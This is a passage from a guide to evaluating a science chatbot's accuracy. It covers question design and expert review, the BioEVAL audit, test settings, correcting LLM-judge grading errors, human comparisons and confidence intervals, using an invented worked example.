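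One chemistry exercise asks for the pH of a 0.10-molar solution of acetic acid, whose acid dissociation constant K is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The usual shortcut takes the concentration of hydrogen ions, x, to be √(Kc), where c is the concentration of the acid, and gives a pH of 2.87. The test writer changes c to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ molar. In such a dilute solution, about a third of the acid molecules release a hydrogen ion, so the shortcut gives an inaccurate pH of 4.37, while solving the full equation x²/(c − x) = K gives 4.46. The new version tests whether the chatbot checks the conditions for using a formula.

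The lecturer uses one version of each exercise. Writing five versions each of 60 exercises would be quicker, but a chatbot that fails one version will often fail the others. If the results for versions of the same exercise had a correlation of 0.8, the 300 questions would be only as informative as about 70 unrelated ones (300/(1 + 4 × 0.8)).

Two experts then solve every draft without seeing the answer key and note any assumptions they had to make. At ten minutes per question, this takes 120 hours and is probably the most expensive step. If both experts' answers match the key, the question stays. Otherwise, they discuss it with the writer and repair or drop it.

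On the acetic acid question, one expert gets 4.46, which matches the key, and the other uses the shortcut and gets 4.37. A tolerance of 5% is too wide for this question because it would accept any pH from 4.24 to 4.68, including the shortcut's answer. The experts therefore set the tolerance at 0.02.

The test's designers do not use chatbots to select questions, because dropping questions that a chatbot tends to get right or wrong would change the score the test is supposed to measure.

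### How BioEVAL checked its questions

Experts wrote and checked the questions in *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a PhD-level bioengineering test, but most of the independent checking came after the models were tested. Twenty-two research groups in North America, Europe and Asia each wrote about 20 multiple-choice questions. The head of each group reviewed its questions, and a central team checked them again. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 21 models answered the resulting 380 questions.

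Ye and colleagues then picked 20 questions that all the models had answered correctly and 20 that at most three models had, and mixed them together for an audit. Without knowing how the models had done, experts from 17 groups voted on whether to keep, revise or remove each question.

| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that almost every model missed | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that every model got right | 15 | 5 | 0 |
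| All 40 | 19 | 19 | 2 |

The reviewers attributed many of the questions that almost every chatbot got wrong to ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or a second answer that an expert could defend. The audit was deliberately limited to extreme cases, so its results don't show that half of all BioEVAL questions need changes.

A review of wrong answers alone would have missed the five flagged questions that every model got right. If a quarter of the 340 unaudited questions had similar problems, 85 more would need revision, although some of the changes might be minor.

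Ye and colleagues left the 21 flagged questions out of the final scores. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 90% of the other 359 right. Models had failed most of the dropped questions, so removing them raised the average score. Auditing the questions before the test avoids this problem, because nobody yet knows which models a change would help. Ye and colleagues plan to audit first in future versions.

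### Public or secret questions

Publishing the questions lets other people find mistakes, as the Yale physicists did in published physics tests. It also lets readers judge whether the questions are as hard as the tester says. But developers may train future models on the questions, which would make a later test with the same questions unreliable.

BioEVAL keeps its questions private. Ye and colleagues plan to let approved users test models through an interface that supplies questions and marks answers without revealing the answer key. They acknowledge that this leaves a small team to decide disputed answers. NIST has also announced a programme that tests models on sealed data, starting with image analysis.

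Testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions, so the tester can't keep them completely secret and has to rely on the company's rules about how it uses customers' data.

If the test will run only once, the lecturer should publish everything afterwards, because later training can't affect answers already collected. If it will run every year, it makes more sense to publish one question from each combination of topic and type and keep the other 240 secret. Even a few examples would improve on some company reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three reports on leading models and found that reporting across the industry was weak on example questions and details of the test conditions.

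### Fixing the test conditions

Technical settings can change a score more than the choice of model does. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a cybersecurity test whose software stopped each reply at the first line break. The reasoning model Qwen3.6 reached a line break before giving an answer, so the software recorded an empty reply. Letting the model finish and fixing how the software read the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

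Before the test begins, the lecturer records these details:

- the exact model version, the company or service that runs it, and the dates of testing
- the reasoning setting, temperature and maximum length of the reply
- the available tools, and what happens if a safety filter blocks a question
- the full prompt, including any instructions about the form of the answer

The lecturer can use either the chatbot's website or its programming interface, which lets a program send the questions. Students use the website, but it may add hidden instructions, remember earlier chats or change models without notice. Typing in 1,200 questions at a minute each would take 20 hours. The programming interface gives more control and complete records, but its default settings may differ from the website's. The lecturer uses the programming interface for the main test, then enters 60 questions on the website,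 one for each combination of topic and question type. This smaller check would reveal only a large difference between the two.

The test designer must also choose whether to let the chatbot use tools such as web search and code execution. Turning them on may bring the test closer to what students experience, but a web search could find the answer to an altered textbook exercise. The lecturer's claim is about the chatbot without tools, so they stay off in this test. If the students' version runs code by default, a second test with code but no web search would be useful, with its score reported separately.

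BioEVAL set the temperature to zero where possible to make the results reproducible. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The lecturer therefore keeps the default temperature, which is also closer to what students use.

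The lecturer needs to try out the prompt on questions that don't count towards the score. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions to tune the prompt and settings, and the rest for the final score, which would leave only 60 to 90 of the lecturer's 300 questions for the score. The network adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, and a test of ordinary use needs little tuning. Twenty sound draft questions left out of the final 300 should be enough to show whether the chatbot follows the instructions and the software reads its answers correctly.

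### Marking the answers and checking the marks

A language model marks the 1,200 answers using the key, the tolerances and the lists of required points. In this invented example, it accepts 1,112 answers and rejects 88.

Experts review all 88 rejected answers, together with an accepted answer from each of 200 randomly chosen questions. They see the answers in random order and without the marks. At five minutes per answer, the review takes 24 hours. If the experts find a faulty question, the lecturer drops it for every chatbot and reports the score with and without it.

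Suppose the experts find no faulty questions but decide that 16 of the rejected answers are right, which raises the number of correct answers to 1,128, or 94.0%. They also find that 2 of the 200 accepted answers they check are wrong. One used the shortcut on the acetic acid question, and the grader accepted it because 4.37 is close to 4.46. If the same 1% error rate applies to all 1,112 accepted answers, about 11 are wrong, and the score falls to 93.1%.

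This correction is uncertain because finding 2 wrong answers in 200 is consistent with a rate from 0.3% to 3.6%. The grader may therefore have accepted between 3 and 40 wrong answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a chatbot's true accuracy is a, the grader accepts a share

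sensitivity × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives

a = (share accepted + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the sensitivity is about 98.6% and the specificity about 86.7%. With 92.7% of answers accepted, the formula again gives 93.1%.

Using the same two rates for another chatbot would be risky, because its mistakes may be easier or harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2025) describes a biology test in which the grader could hardly tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with another model. Several correction methods then ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. If the lecturer tests a second chatbot, the experts should review a separate sample of its answers.

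### Students or experts as the comparison

The lecturer's claim has a fixed threshold, so testing it doesn't require a human comparison, but a score of 93% is easier to interpret with one. Students are the better comparison for testing whether the chatbot knows more than its users, and experts for testing whether it could replace a tutor. Experts' mistakes can also reveal unclear questions.

The two experts who solved the draft questions already provide an expert score. If the lecturer counts only the final 300 questions, that score will be too high, because the experts' agreement helped decide which questions stayed. A fair comparison would need different experts. BioEVAL has no human comparison, but Ye and colleagues plan to add one that ranges from undergraduates to professors.

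To compare the chatbot with students, 40 students could each answer 30 questions from a set of 300 under exam conditions, which gives four answers to every question. Volunteers may be stronger than average, so the lecturer should compare their course marks with those of the whole class.

Such details are often missing from published tests. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human comparison, 47 of them with a numerical score, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

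### Reporting the results

The usual confidence interval works badly for small groups of questions. For a score of 92% on 25 questions, it runs from 81% to 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that, even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a score p on n questions is

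[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 92% on 25 questions, the Wilson interval is 75% to 98%.

The table shows invented results for the lecturer's test after the review of rejected answers, with Wilson intervals in brackets. The intervals are slightly too wide because each score is an average over four attempts, but n is the number of questions.

| Science | Short facts | Calculations | Procedures | Explanations | All types |
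|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 99% (85–100) | 96% (80–99) | 90% (72–97) | 95% (79–99) | 95% (89–98) |
| Chemistry | 98% (83–100) | 94% (78–99) | 80% (61–91) | 92% (75–98) | 91% (84–95) |
| Biology | 100% (87–100) | 97% (82–100) | 91% (74–97) | 96% (80–99) | 96% (90–98) |
| All sciences | 99% (93–100) | 96% (88–98) | 87% (78–93) | 94% (87–98) | 94% (91–96) |

The chatbot is clearly less accurate on procedures than on short facts. Chemistry procedures have the lowest score, but the intervals are too wide to show that they are harder for the chatbot than physics procedures.

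If the lecturer compares two chatbots in each of the 12 combinations of science and question type, testing each at the 5% level, the probability that chance alone produces at least one "significant" difference is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the comparisons are independent. The free software *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.4%, before any difference counts as significant.

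The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. On an exam with 40% short facts, 30% calculations, 10% procedures and 20% explanations, the same chatbot would score about 96%. The lecturer should publish the scores for each type of question so that colleagues can estimate the chatbot's score on their own exams.

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score and, when comparing models, the difference between their scores on the same questions. However, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a stated margin of 3 points should be 6.

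Correcting for wrong answers that the grader accepted lowers the lecturer's score from 94.0% to 93.1%. The lower end of the interval falls from 90.7%, which appeared to support the original claim, to 89.7%, even before allowing for the uncertainty of the correction. The lecturer can report that the chatbot's accuracy is probably above 90%, but the test does not establish this at the confidence level chosen in advance.
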